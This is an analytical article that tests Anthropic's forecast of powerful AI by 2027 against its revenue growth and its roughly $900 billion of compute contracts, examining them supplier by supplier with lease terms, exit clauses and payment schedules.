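# Anthropic's compute commitments and revenue growth as tests of its powerful-AI forecast

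## The forecast and the terms needed to test it

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president, founded it in 2021 to focus on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share offering, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

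Anthropic's leaders have predicted since 2024 that AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could exist within a few years, and in March 2025 the company gave a date of late 2026 or early 2027. Its finances offer an outside check on this forecast. The company has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same months of 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus for both figures. Whether these figures support the forecast depends on what exactly Anthropic has forecast, and on what it would have bought and earned if the forecast were wrong.

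### The definition of powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the usual term, artificial general intelligence, and writes of "powerful AI" instead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, defined it as a model, probably similar in form to today's language models, with six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
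2. It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It uses them, whether to order materials or to direct an experiment, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and finishes them on its own, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
4. It has no body, but through a computer it can control existing robots, tools and laboratory equipment.
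5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarized the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and has used the phrase in that sense since.

A system has to meet all six conditions together, so a model that proves theorems but needs a supervisor every hour falls short. Only the fifth condition concerns hardware, and Amodei noted that it matched the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Money can buy that condition directly but not the first, so a company could build a large business running millions of copies of a middling model without having powerful AI.

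### The date and the odds

Anthropic stated its forecast more firmly as it repeated it. Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. On March 6, 2025, in a submission to the White House's science and technology office, Anthropic (2025) anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page that presented the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This wording turns what had been the earliest plausible date into a central estimate. The page attributes the expectation to Amodei's essay, which had made a much weaker claim.

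The definition loosened at the same time. Both March 2025 texts list four properties, which include intellect "matching or exceeding" that of Nobel winners but not the millions of copies, though the submission still uses the country of geniuses as a helpful image. A Nobel-level system that ran in small numbers would therefore meet the 2025 definition but not the 2024 one. The stricter 2024 definition is the better test because Amodei repeated it in full in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In that essay, he saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few.

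A month later, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on timing. Amodei first put the chance of powerful AI arriving within ten years at 90%, and later at "99%, 95%". He attributed his remaining doubt to possible upheaval in the world, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and to work whose quality is hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He called his near-term estimate a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He did not make clear which range the even odds applied to, so the claim could mean a 50% chance by early 2028 or by early 2029. He also said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two.

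So there are at least three claims: an expected arrival by early 2027, roughly even odds by early 2029, and odds of 90% or more by early 2036. One can fail while another holds. Suppose the chance is 50% by February 2029 and 95% by February 2036. That leaves 45% for the seven years in between and 5% for later or never. If February 2029 arrives without powerful AI, and nobody has learned anything else in the meantime, the chance of seeing it by 2036 becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%. Starting from Amodei's lower figure of 90%, the same calculation gives 80%. Missing the 2029 date therefore lowers the 2036 probability by only five to ten points. It would not refute the even odds either, because events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. The March 2025 sentence is much easier to refute, because it is wrong if the spring of 2027 passes without powerful AI.

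Technical evidence also affects the near date and the ten-year claim differently. Amodei told Patel that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment. A year of slow progress on it would push back the near date but barely change the ten-year odds. If skills that models learn on checkable tasks turned out not to carry over to uncheckable ones, that would weaken the ten-year claim, because his lasting doubt is about whether they do.

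Two things complicate any interpretation of the date. The first is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability existing and customers paying for it on a large scale. Amodei added a footnote to his January essay saying that many social consequences might come a few years after the technical arrival, so revenue could look ordinary in the year the forecast comes true. The second is Anthropic's own conduct. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and argued that developers must slow down. A delay caused by companies choosing to slow down would be much weaker evidence against the forecast than one caused by their methods stalling.

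### Compute, gigawatts and lead times

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Because chips differ between makers and generations, the industry measures sites by their electrical power, in gigawatts (billions of watts). Amodei told Patel that one gigawatt costs on the order of $10–15 billion a year, and he estimated the industry's 2026 construction at 10 to 15 gigawatts.

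In its 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take networked clusters drawing about five gigawatts. At Amodei's price, that much capacity would cost $50–75 billion a year. Under the fifth condition of his definition, the same machines would then run the copies, so this is also a rough estimate of what a country of geniuses would cost to run. The estimate is loose because the projection concerned frontier models in general, but it shows that a company could sincerely believe the forecast while planning to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on its largest cluster.

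Training builds a model, and inference runs it for customers. Both use the same stock of compute, so customer demand determines how much is left for training. Amodei illustrated this to Patel with a toy example in which a company decides in advance to spend $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it goes to inference and supports $150 billion of revenue, the other half goes to training, and the company makes $50 billion of profit. If customers want less than the company expected, more compute is free for training and the company may lose money. If they want more, less compute is left for research and profit rises.

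A firm that expects to train powerful AI could sign the same contract for a gigawatt of compute as a firm that expects only strong sales of coding tools, so readers can't tell from the contract alone which outcome a firm expects.

Anthropic also has to buy compute early. Amodei estimates that a data center takes a year or two to build and reserve, so Anthropic would have had to arrange its capacity for late 2026 and early 2027 between late 2024 and early 2026. Contracts from the autumn of 2026 mostly concern 2027, 2028 and the years after. They are weak evidence of how seriously the company took its March 2025 forecast when the forecast date was still two years away, and better evidence of how seriously it took the range of one to three years that Amodei gave in February 2026.

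### Run-rate and recognized revenue

Discussions of Anthropic use two measures of revenue, which can differ by a factor of two. Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A company that earned $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned almost nothing in the months before.

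Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was much higher than the revenue it recognized that year. Amodei told Patel that revenue went from $1 billion to $9–10 billion during 2025, and he described the figure at the start of 2026 as annualized. The Associated Press reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier, which implies about $2.5 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Even if every month of the last quarter had matched the year-end run rate, that quarter would have added about $2.5 billion. Anthropic therefore recognized at most about $5 billion in 2025, roughly half its year-end run rate.

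The same gap between run rate and recognized revenue exists now. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the run rate had reached $81 billion in the November filing. Recognized revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual pace. Neither number is misleading by itself, but dividing one by the other gives a misleading growth rate. The $81 billion run rate is at least sixteen times recognized revenue for 2025, but only about eight times the run rate at the start of 2026. The forecast's defenders and critics both argue from growth rates, so this difference could change their conclusions.

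### What would make a financial fact a test

A fact supports the forecast only if it is more likely when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. In the notation of probability, with F for the forecast and E for the evidence:

odds of F after seeing E = odds of F before × P(E if F is true) ÷ P(E if F is false)

If someone starts at even odds and learns a fact that is three times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, they should move to 75%. If the fact is only 1.2 times as likely, they should move to about 55%. If it is equally likely either way, they should stay at 50%, however large the figure involved.

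Revenue is the obvious measure for testing the forecast, but Amodei has given a reason to treat it with care. He told Patel that existing training methods might fall short of the full "country of geniuses" and still be "enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue". On his account, enormous revenue is likely even if powerful AI in the strict sense does not arrive on time. The diffusion lag also makes modest revenue possible even if powerful AI does arrive. Fast growth might be good evidence that AI will not stall until the 2040s, but nearly useless for telling whether powerful AI will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

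Whether the forecast is true is a separate question from whether Anthropic's leaders believe it. They could be sincere and mistaken, or right about a date they only half believed. Revenue is mainly evidence about whether the forecast is true, because it comes from customers, who pay for what the models can do today and need no view about 2027. The compute contracts are mainly evidence about belief, because Anthropic's leaders decide whether to sign them. They are better evidence of belief than essays or policy submissions, since a writer loses little if an essay is wrong.

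Anthropic's belief in its forecast can still be indirect evidence that the forecast is true. Its staff see models months before the public does, and Amodei cited how the next few months' models look as one reason for his confidence. If the contracts showed that this confidence was real, outsiders would have some reason to share it, though they should discount it somewhat because people tend to expect great things of what they build.

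Using Anthropic's compute purchases to test its belief in the forecast requires knowing how much a believer would buy. Patel assumed that anyone who expected a country of geniuses would want the biggest data center they could get, and he found Anthropic's relative caution hard to reconcile with its dates. Amodei answered that buying compute for a particular date could bankrupt the company if powerful AI arrived a year later. Their disagreement depends partly on which claim is being tested. Someone who expects powerful AI by early 2027 without qualification has reason to buy nearly all the compute on offer, while someone who gives it even odds by 2029 has to be able to pay the bills whether or not it arrives by then.

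## The chip and cloud contracts, supplier by supplier

Anthropic signed nearly all of its large compute contracts between October 2025 and October 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* appeared in September, and Anthropic signed more deals before its prospectus came out on October 26. The prospectus and its amendments made public many of the contracts' terms, including minimum payments, end dates and the conditions under which Anthropic can leave the contracts.

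The date when capacity arrives is the most useful contract term for testing the forecast. Anthropic could have ordered machines for autumn 2026 because it expected powerful AI on the March 2025 schedule, but it must have had more than that schedule in mind when it ordered machines that first arrive in 2027 or 2028 and stay under contract for years.

### The 2025 agreements

On October 23, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google develops with the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) put the value at tens of billions of dollars and the new capacity at "well over a gigawatt" in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) gave the same figures and said Anthropic would train and serve Claude on the chips. Neither company published the exact price, the contract's length or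 the terms for ending it.

This contract fits the March 2025 forecast better than any other. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and October 2025 was 14 months before the end of 2026. But the price suggests that Anthropic would use the chips beyond the forecast date. Twenty billion dollars, the least that "tens of billions" can mean, would pay for one gigawatt for 16 to 24 months at Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion a year. Chips switched on in mid-2026 would then stay in use into the second half of 2027, and longer if the price was higher.

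In November 2025 Anthropic signed a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia for capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Tradebytes (2026) lists the deal at $30 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the commitment has grown to at least $44.9 billion in the amended prospectus, to be spent from November 2026 to June 2033. That averages $6.7 billion a year, which pays for about half a gigawatt at Amodei's price.

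Anthropic has little freedom to leave this contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), citing the November 10 amendment, reports that Anthropic can end the contract if Microsoft commits a material breach and doesn't remedy it, and can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The right to cancel late blocks may be useful, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was running behind schedule.

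Spending starts in November 2026, at the opening of the forecast window, but the contract's length fits the forecast less well. If Anthropic spent the minimum evenly, it would have paid about $2.8 billion, or 6% of the total, by the end of March 2027. The other 94% would pay for compute in the six years after the date Anthropic gave the White House.

The third agreement of 2025 was for Anthropic's own data centers. Tradebytes lists it as a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers. The deal grew into a much larger program, Anthropic Direct, whose first site opened in 2026.

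### Google and Broadcom, spring 2026

Google became Anthropic's largest supplier in the spring of 2026. In April the two companies announced an agreement, with Broadcom as a partner, for TPU capacity that begins to arrive in 2027. Press reports give the same start date but different sizes, about 3.5 gigawatts and 5 gigawatts. The two figures probably measure different things. The Decoder describes five gigawatts as everything Google is providing under the partnership, including the cloud contract that starts in 2027, so the 3.5 gigawatts may cover only a single contract.

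The price is also unclear. Google and Anthropic did not announce one, but The Information later reported $200 billion over five years. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a hosting agreement signed with Google in March 2026 and amended several times through October. Anthropic put the minimum it must spend from April 2026 to July 2033 at about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, warns that the reported $200 billion and the minimum may not cover the same agreements. Both figures could also be correct for a single agreement if Anthropic plans to spend far more than the minimum.

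The arithmetic supports the second reading. The minimum averages $16.5 billion a year, which buys 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts at Amodei's price per gigawatt. The reported $200 billion averages $40 billion a year, which buys 2.7 to 4 gigawatts, much closer to the announced size. The announced gigawatts are therefore best treated as the capacity Anthropic hopes to use, and the minimum as the amount it has to pay.

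If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays Google the difference. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google materially breaches it and fails to fix the breach, so a drop in customer demand would not release Anthropic. The spending period began in April 2026, before any of the new capacity existed, because Anthropic was already running Claude on Google's chips.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125–150 billion but leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments. The final amount depends on how much capacity arrives, how Anthropic deploys it, the price, and whether certain deployment conditions are met.

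None of the new Google capacity could serve a powerful AI system that arrived in late 2026, and only the first deliveries could serve one that arrived in early 2027. Ordering chips for 2028 to 2031 makes sense if Anthropic expects to need vast amounts of compute in those years, whether or not powerful AI has arrived.

### Amazon, April 2026

Amazon and Anthropic announced their agreement around April 20, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity to train and run Claude. Tradebytes reported that nearly 1 gigawatt would be ready by the end of 2026. The chips Anthropic uses through Amazon's cloud service include Trainium, which Amazon designs.

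Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, according to the amended prospectus. As with Google, Anthropic must pay any shortfall and can exit the contract only if Amazon breaches it and fails to correct the breach.

At Amodei's price, the announced 5 gigawatts would cost $500–750 billion over ten years, so the announced $110 billion would pay for only 15–22% of it. Trainium chips may be cheaper than the industry average, and Amazon won't deliver all 5 gigawatts at the start, but neither would explain a gap that large. The 5 gigawatts are a maximum that Anthropic may grow into. Its firm commitment is about $11 billion a year, enough for roughly one gigawatt.

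That one gigawatt is close to what Amazon planned to deliver by December 2026, so this contract added capacity in time for the forecast date. But Anthropic also promised to keep paying until 2036, and Amodei puts the chance of powerful AI by then at 90% or more. A buyer concerned only with the 2027 date would have had no reason to accept a ten-year term unless it was the only way to get the first year's chips. Amazon may well have insisted on a long term, since it has to recover the cost of the buildings.

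### SpaceX, from May 2026

The agreements with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, look different because they cover capacity in its large AI data centers, which were already running when Anthropic signed. In early May 2026 Anthropic took more than 300 megawatts (0.3 gigawatts) at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and soon after extended the deal to a second site, Colossus II, as Tech Monitor reported. IDC (2026) puts the hardware at roughly 220,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use.

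SpaceX published the terms on May 20 in the prospectus for its share offering, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came into service. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total if neither company ends them early. If either gave notice, Anthropic would owe about three more monthly payments, or $3.75 billion.

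Further agreements up to October have made the arrangement much larger. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is more than the average yearly minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined.

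Leaving has also become a little harder. The prospectus gives two periods in which neither side can cancel, one ending in January 2027 and the other in March 2027, after which the 90 days' notice applies again. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that Anthropic could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Between December 2026 and those dates, it would pay at most about $19 billion, less than a sixth of the headline total.

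The SpaceX contract's dates match the March 2025 forecast more closely than any other contract's. Full capacity arrives in December 2026, and Anthropic can start to give it up in the spring of 2027. But the exit terms make it doubtful that the forecast was the reason for these dates, because SpaceX can leave on the same notice as Anthropic. If Anthropic had been confident that a "country of geniuses" would need machines in the spring of 2027, it would have had good reason to secure them for longer and to resist a clause letting SpaceX take them away, though SpaceX may not have offered firmer terms.

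Cape Fear Advisors suggest a more ordinary purpose for the SpaceX capacity, which is to help Anthropic meet demand that outran its supply in 2026 until the data centers open in 2027 and 2028. They expect Anthropic to give up this capacity first, because it costs more than any other supply line the company names and because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

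### AMD, Nscale, Lambda and smaller suppliers

Several of the later contracts depend on things that have not happened yet. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to sell Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts of its most powerful chips. Cape Fear Advisors found that by November Anthropic had added pricing, financing and capacity terms to that commitment's conditions. At Amodei's price, the full 2 gigawatts would cost $20–30 billion a year to run, but Anthropic could end up buying less.

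Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, younger companies that raise money to buy AI chips and rent them out. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and $34.9 billion with Lambda. Both contracts are in some doubt. Nscale has promised its "best efforts" to find financing, but had not yet found it as of November 19, according to technology analyst Nick Patience. Lambda missed a deadline for securing the lease on its building, so Anthropic can now terminate the contract.

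The size of the deal helps explain Nscale's difficulty. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared each contract's yearly value with the supplier's revenue, and Nscale's contract came to about 23 times its current revenue. Lenders who finance a company in that position are in effect lending against Anthropic's promise to pay.

Akamai, an older company best known for speeding up websites, is a safer supplier on a smaller scale. Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years, or $1.66 billion a year, which is 39% of Akamai's annual revenue. The figure comes from Akamai's filings, and Anthropic doesn't name Akamai in its prospectus. CoreWeave, another neocloud, has mentioned Anthropic as a customer in press releases and an investor presentation, but the size of the contract is not public.

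The headline sums of the contracts with AMD, Nscale and Lambda overstate how much they matter to the forecast. Anthropic will pay for the capacity only if the supplier builds it, and little or none of it can arrive by early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay only 2% of its conditional or terminable commitments by September 2027. A company that signs such a contract loses little money if its expectations turn out wrong in the first year or two, but it also gets little help if they turn out right.

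### Anthropic Direct

In most of these deals, Anthropic rents ready-to-use computing capacity from a cloud company. Under Anthropic Direct, it leases the chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings, for which partners find the land, secure the power and manage the site. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports rent of $125.2 billion over a five-year lease, before interest. Anthropic expects the program to take a growing share of its compute spending, partly to reduce its dependence on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it.

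The main feature of Anthropic Direct is that Anthropic commits to the building and its power first and orders the chips later, when, in the words of the prospectus, "our specific compute needs are more certain". Chips make up most of the cost of a gigawatt site, so the company can hold a place in the queue for power and construction while putting off most of the spending. It can also wait to choose among four families of chips, from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, because it has written software that spreads its work across all of them.

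Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of the power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Some of these are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses what it ordered. Some planned sites will burn natural gas on-site, and Anthropic bears the uncapped fuel cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center operator's electricity contract.

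Global Data Center Hub sees the main risk in the power contracts. A lender who has financed chips can take them back and rent them to somebody else, but a gas plant built for one group of data centers is worth much less without its tenant. Over a 20-year term, Anthropic would replace the chips in a building three or four times, and it will be paying for some of these sites in the 2040s. The power contracts suggest that Anthropic expects to need large amounts of computing for a very long time, but they are almost no help in working out whether it expects powerful AI in 2027 or 2029, because two years is a small difference over 20 years.

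The later chip orders will be more informative, since Anthropic places them closer to the date of use, when it knows more about its models' progress. If it filled its buildings with chips as fast as they opened during 2027, without customers already waiting for the capacity, it would be a sign that the company expected a sudden jump in its models' abilities. Slow ordering would be harder to interpret, because the company might be waiting for better chips.

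### How the chip leases work

Anthropic leases much of its hardware because the chips for a single large site cost tens of billions of dollars. The biggest known example is code-named Project North Star. A week before the prospectus, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described it as a $60 billion purchase of Google's TPUs with a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. Banks announced the financing, by then $63 billion, on October 26.

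The arrangement uses a special purpose vehicle, a new company whose only business is to own the equipment. The company buys the chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, using loans and money from investors such as Blackstone, a large private investment firm. Anthropic leases the hardware, and its rent repays the lenders and gives the investors their return, which for Blackstone would be more than 10%. EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026) puts the first deliveries in 2027. The new company owes the debt, so Anthropic owes rent instead of loan payments, but the lenders still rely on Anthropic's ability to pay.

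North Star is a rare source for what the chips cost, because Anthropic blacked out the prices in the contracts it filed. It puts the cost at $60 billion for 1.5 gigawatts, or $40 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years with no financing cost, that would be $8 billion a year per gigawatt. With a 10% return on all the money, it would be about $10.6 billion. These figures exclude buildings, electricity and staff, so they are fairly consistent with Amodei's $10–15 billion.

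Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic directly and finances the rent. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, reported the loan at the start of October. Under the contracts filed with the prospectus, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a quarterly fee, and Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of cash. Because Broadcom never hands over any money, Anthropic can use the loan only for chip rent.

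*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it in cash. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.19 billion after two years and $1.56 billion after five.

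This agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, a few weeks after Amodei told Patel that his near date had roughly even odds of being right. The notes suit that view because they let Anthropic use chips now and pay for them later, when it may be earning much more. If the revenue comes one or two years late, the debt will have grown by about 10% or 20%, respectively. That would be expensive, but Anthropic could plan for it.

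### Arrival dates compared with the forecast

Anthropic's planned capacity grows fastest after the forecast date. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) lists 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, so about a third of the 2028 total is due by the end of 2026. Anthropic told the White House that a single training cluster would draw 5 gigawatts by 2027, which matches the 2026 figure, but the company's actual capacity is spread over many sites and also has to serve its customers.

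The signing dates support the same conclusion. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, Anthropic had to order capacity for December 2026 between June and December 2025. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and another $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, according to Global Data Center Hub. By June 30, 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases that had not started to $321.4 billion. Forlini dates $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, but the year-end balances add up to about $105 billion at most, so that date is probably a misreading of the filing.

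Most of the contracts thus came too late for the March 2025 forecast and fit the February 2026 range better. The SpaceX contract is the large exception, because its machines already existed. The length of the contracts isn't evidence against powerful AI arriving early, since a company that built it in 2027 would still need machines to run the copies in 2030. The start dates are more informative. Anthropic arranged to have roughly 5 gigawatts by the date it had named in public, and to add twice that amount in the two years after.

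The table lists the contracts in order of signing. A dash means that the reports named above give no term.

| Contract | Signed | Start | Length | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, up to one million TPUs | October 2025 | During 2026 | – | – |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | November 2025 | November 2026 | To June 2033 | Microsoft's uncorrected breach, or block by block for capacity not delivered |
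| Anthropic Direct, including Fluidstack | From 2025 | First site open in 2026 | Five years for Broadcom's chip leases, 20 for some power and buildings | – |
| Google hosting agreement | March 2026 | April 2026, with new capacity from 2027 | To July 2033 | Google's uncorrected breach |
| Amazon | April 2026 | May 2026 | To April 2036 | Amazon's uncorrected breach |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | May 2026, with full delivery in December | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
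| AMD | 2026 | – | – | Commitment depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms |
| Nscale | 2026 | – | – | Commitment depends on Nscale finding financing |
| Lambda | 2026 | – | – | Anthropic may terminate now, after Lambda missed its lease deadline |
| Akamai | 2026 | – | Seven years | – |
| Further TPU capacity, Google and others | 2026 | 2028 to 2031 | – | Payments depend on delivery, price and deployment conditions |
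| Project North Star | October 2026 | 2027 | – | – |

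## How much of the total is binding, and when it falls due

Press reports put the total of Anthropic's contracts at between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures differ mostly because reporters counted different kinds of contract on different dates. About half of the largest total falls due after 2030, and Anthropic may never have to pay much of the rest. The relevant figure for testing the forecast is the smaller sum that Anthropic has to pay over the next few years.

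### Why the published totals differ

The totals include both purchase commitments and leases that have not started. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a fixed or minimum amount over a stated period, such as $110.0 billion of cloud computing from Amazon by 2036. A lease that has not started is a signed agreement to rent chips or a building that the owner has yet to hand over. Rent normally begins at the handover. Accounting rules keep the lease off the tenant's balance sheet until then, so a company can owe hundreds of billions of dollars in future rent that is not included in its reported debts. Some contracts of both kinds also require Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

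According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started on June 30, 2026, and agreements it signed or amended after that date added about $245 billion. The three figures sum to $832 billion, but Anthropic's measures overlap, so the sum counts some obligations twice. Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing, so reporters had to work out their own.

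Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of purchases from cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The lower figure includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which equals the October minimums for the first three plus $120.5 billion, the most Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX. So even the lowest published total counts the SpaceX contract in full, although Anthropic can leave it in the spring of 2027.

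*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filled in the blank on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion. This covers both purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September 30. Most of the increase from $750 billion probably came from a change in what was counted, since Anthropic is very unlikely to have signed $145 billion of new contracts in a week. On November 10 it raised the total to $900.9 billion.

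| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | June 30 | Purchase commitments only |
| $321.4 billion | June 30 | Leases that had not started |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 filing | Purchases from cloud companies, including SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| Up to $750 billion | October 26 filing | The same purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 filing | All purchase commitments and leases, including later deals |
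| $900.9 billion | November 10 filing | The same, updated |

The largest total excludes further compute agreements that have no fixed price. Anthropic estimates that these could cost another $150–175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

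### How firm the commitments are

Anthropic has the least freedom over the minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean calculates that they add up to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the $895.4 billion total, and average about $34 billion a year.

The least certain part of the total is $213.8 billion, or 24%, in arrangements that Anthropic, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, says either carry termination rights or can begin only once certain conditions are met, such as the supplier finding financing, a building or regulatory approval. The contracts with Nscale and Lambda, worth up to $79.5 billion together, fit this description. Anthropic expects to pay 2% of the $213.8 billion, or $4.3 billion, by September 2027.

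Subtracting the uncertain part leaves $681.6 billion, but some of that may not be binding because of the SpaceX contract. Patience names SpaceX among the largest suppliers in the $895 billion, so Anthropic seems to include the contract in its total. Most of the contract can't be in the uncertain part, because SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month from December, and two months of that would exceed $4.3 billion. If Anthropic counted the whole contract, it could avoid roughly $100 billion of the $681.6 billion by giving notice in early 2027, and the binding part is closer to $580 billion. If it counted only the months it can't cancel, the binding part is the full $681.6 billion.

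Many of the conditions on the uncertain contracts depend on suppliers and their lenders, so Anthropic can't count on being able to drop these contracts at will or on getting the capacity. In the November 2 amendment, it added a warning that suppliers who lose their financing may deliver late, change the price or deliver nothing. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centers. Musk's company sells competing capacity, but bond prices are consistent with his claim. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15% in November.

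Lenders are most likely to refuse when they expect demand for AI to disappoint. The conditional contracts would then tend to lapse when Anthropic needed them least, which makes them safer to sign than firm contracts of the same size. If powerful AI looked close, lenders would probably agree to lend and Anthropic would get its machines. A cautious company could therefore sign such contracts as readily as a confident one.

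### When the money falls due

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the schedule Anthropic gave with the November 10 total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including that first year. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The table divides the schedule into periods and adds yearly averages.

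| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Payments are heaviest from late 2027 to 2030 and probably rise within that period. Cape Fear Advisors found that the longer-term commitments in Anthropic's own table, which are part of the total, grow from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. The average after 2030 is low because few of today's contracts last that long, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic expects to need less compute by then. Broadcom's chip leases run for five years, and the Google and Microsoft minimums end in 2033.

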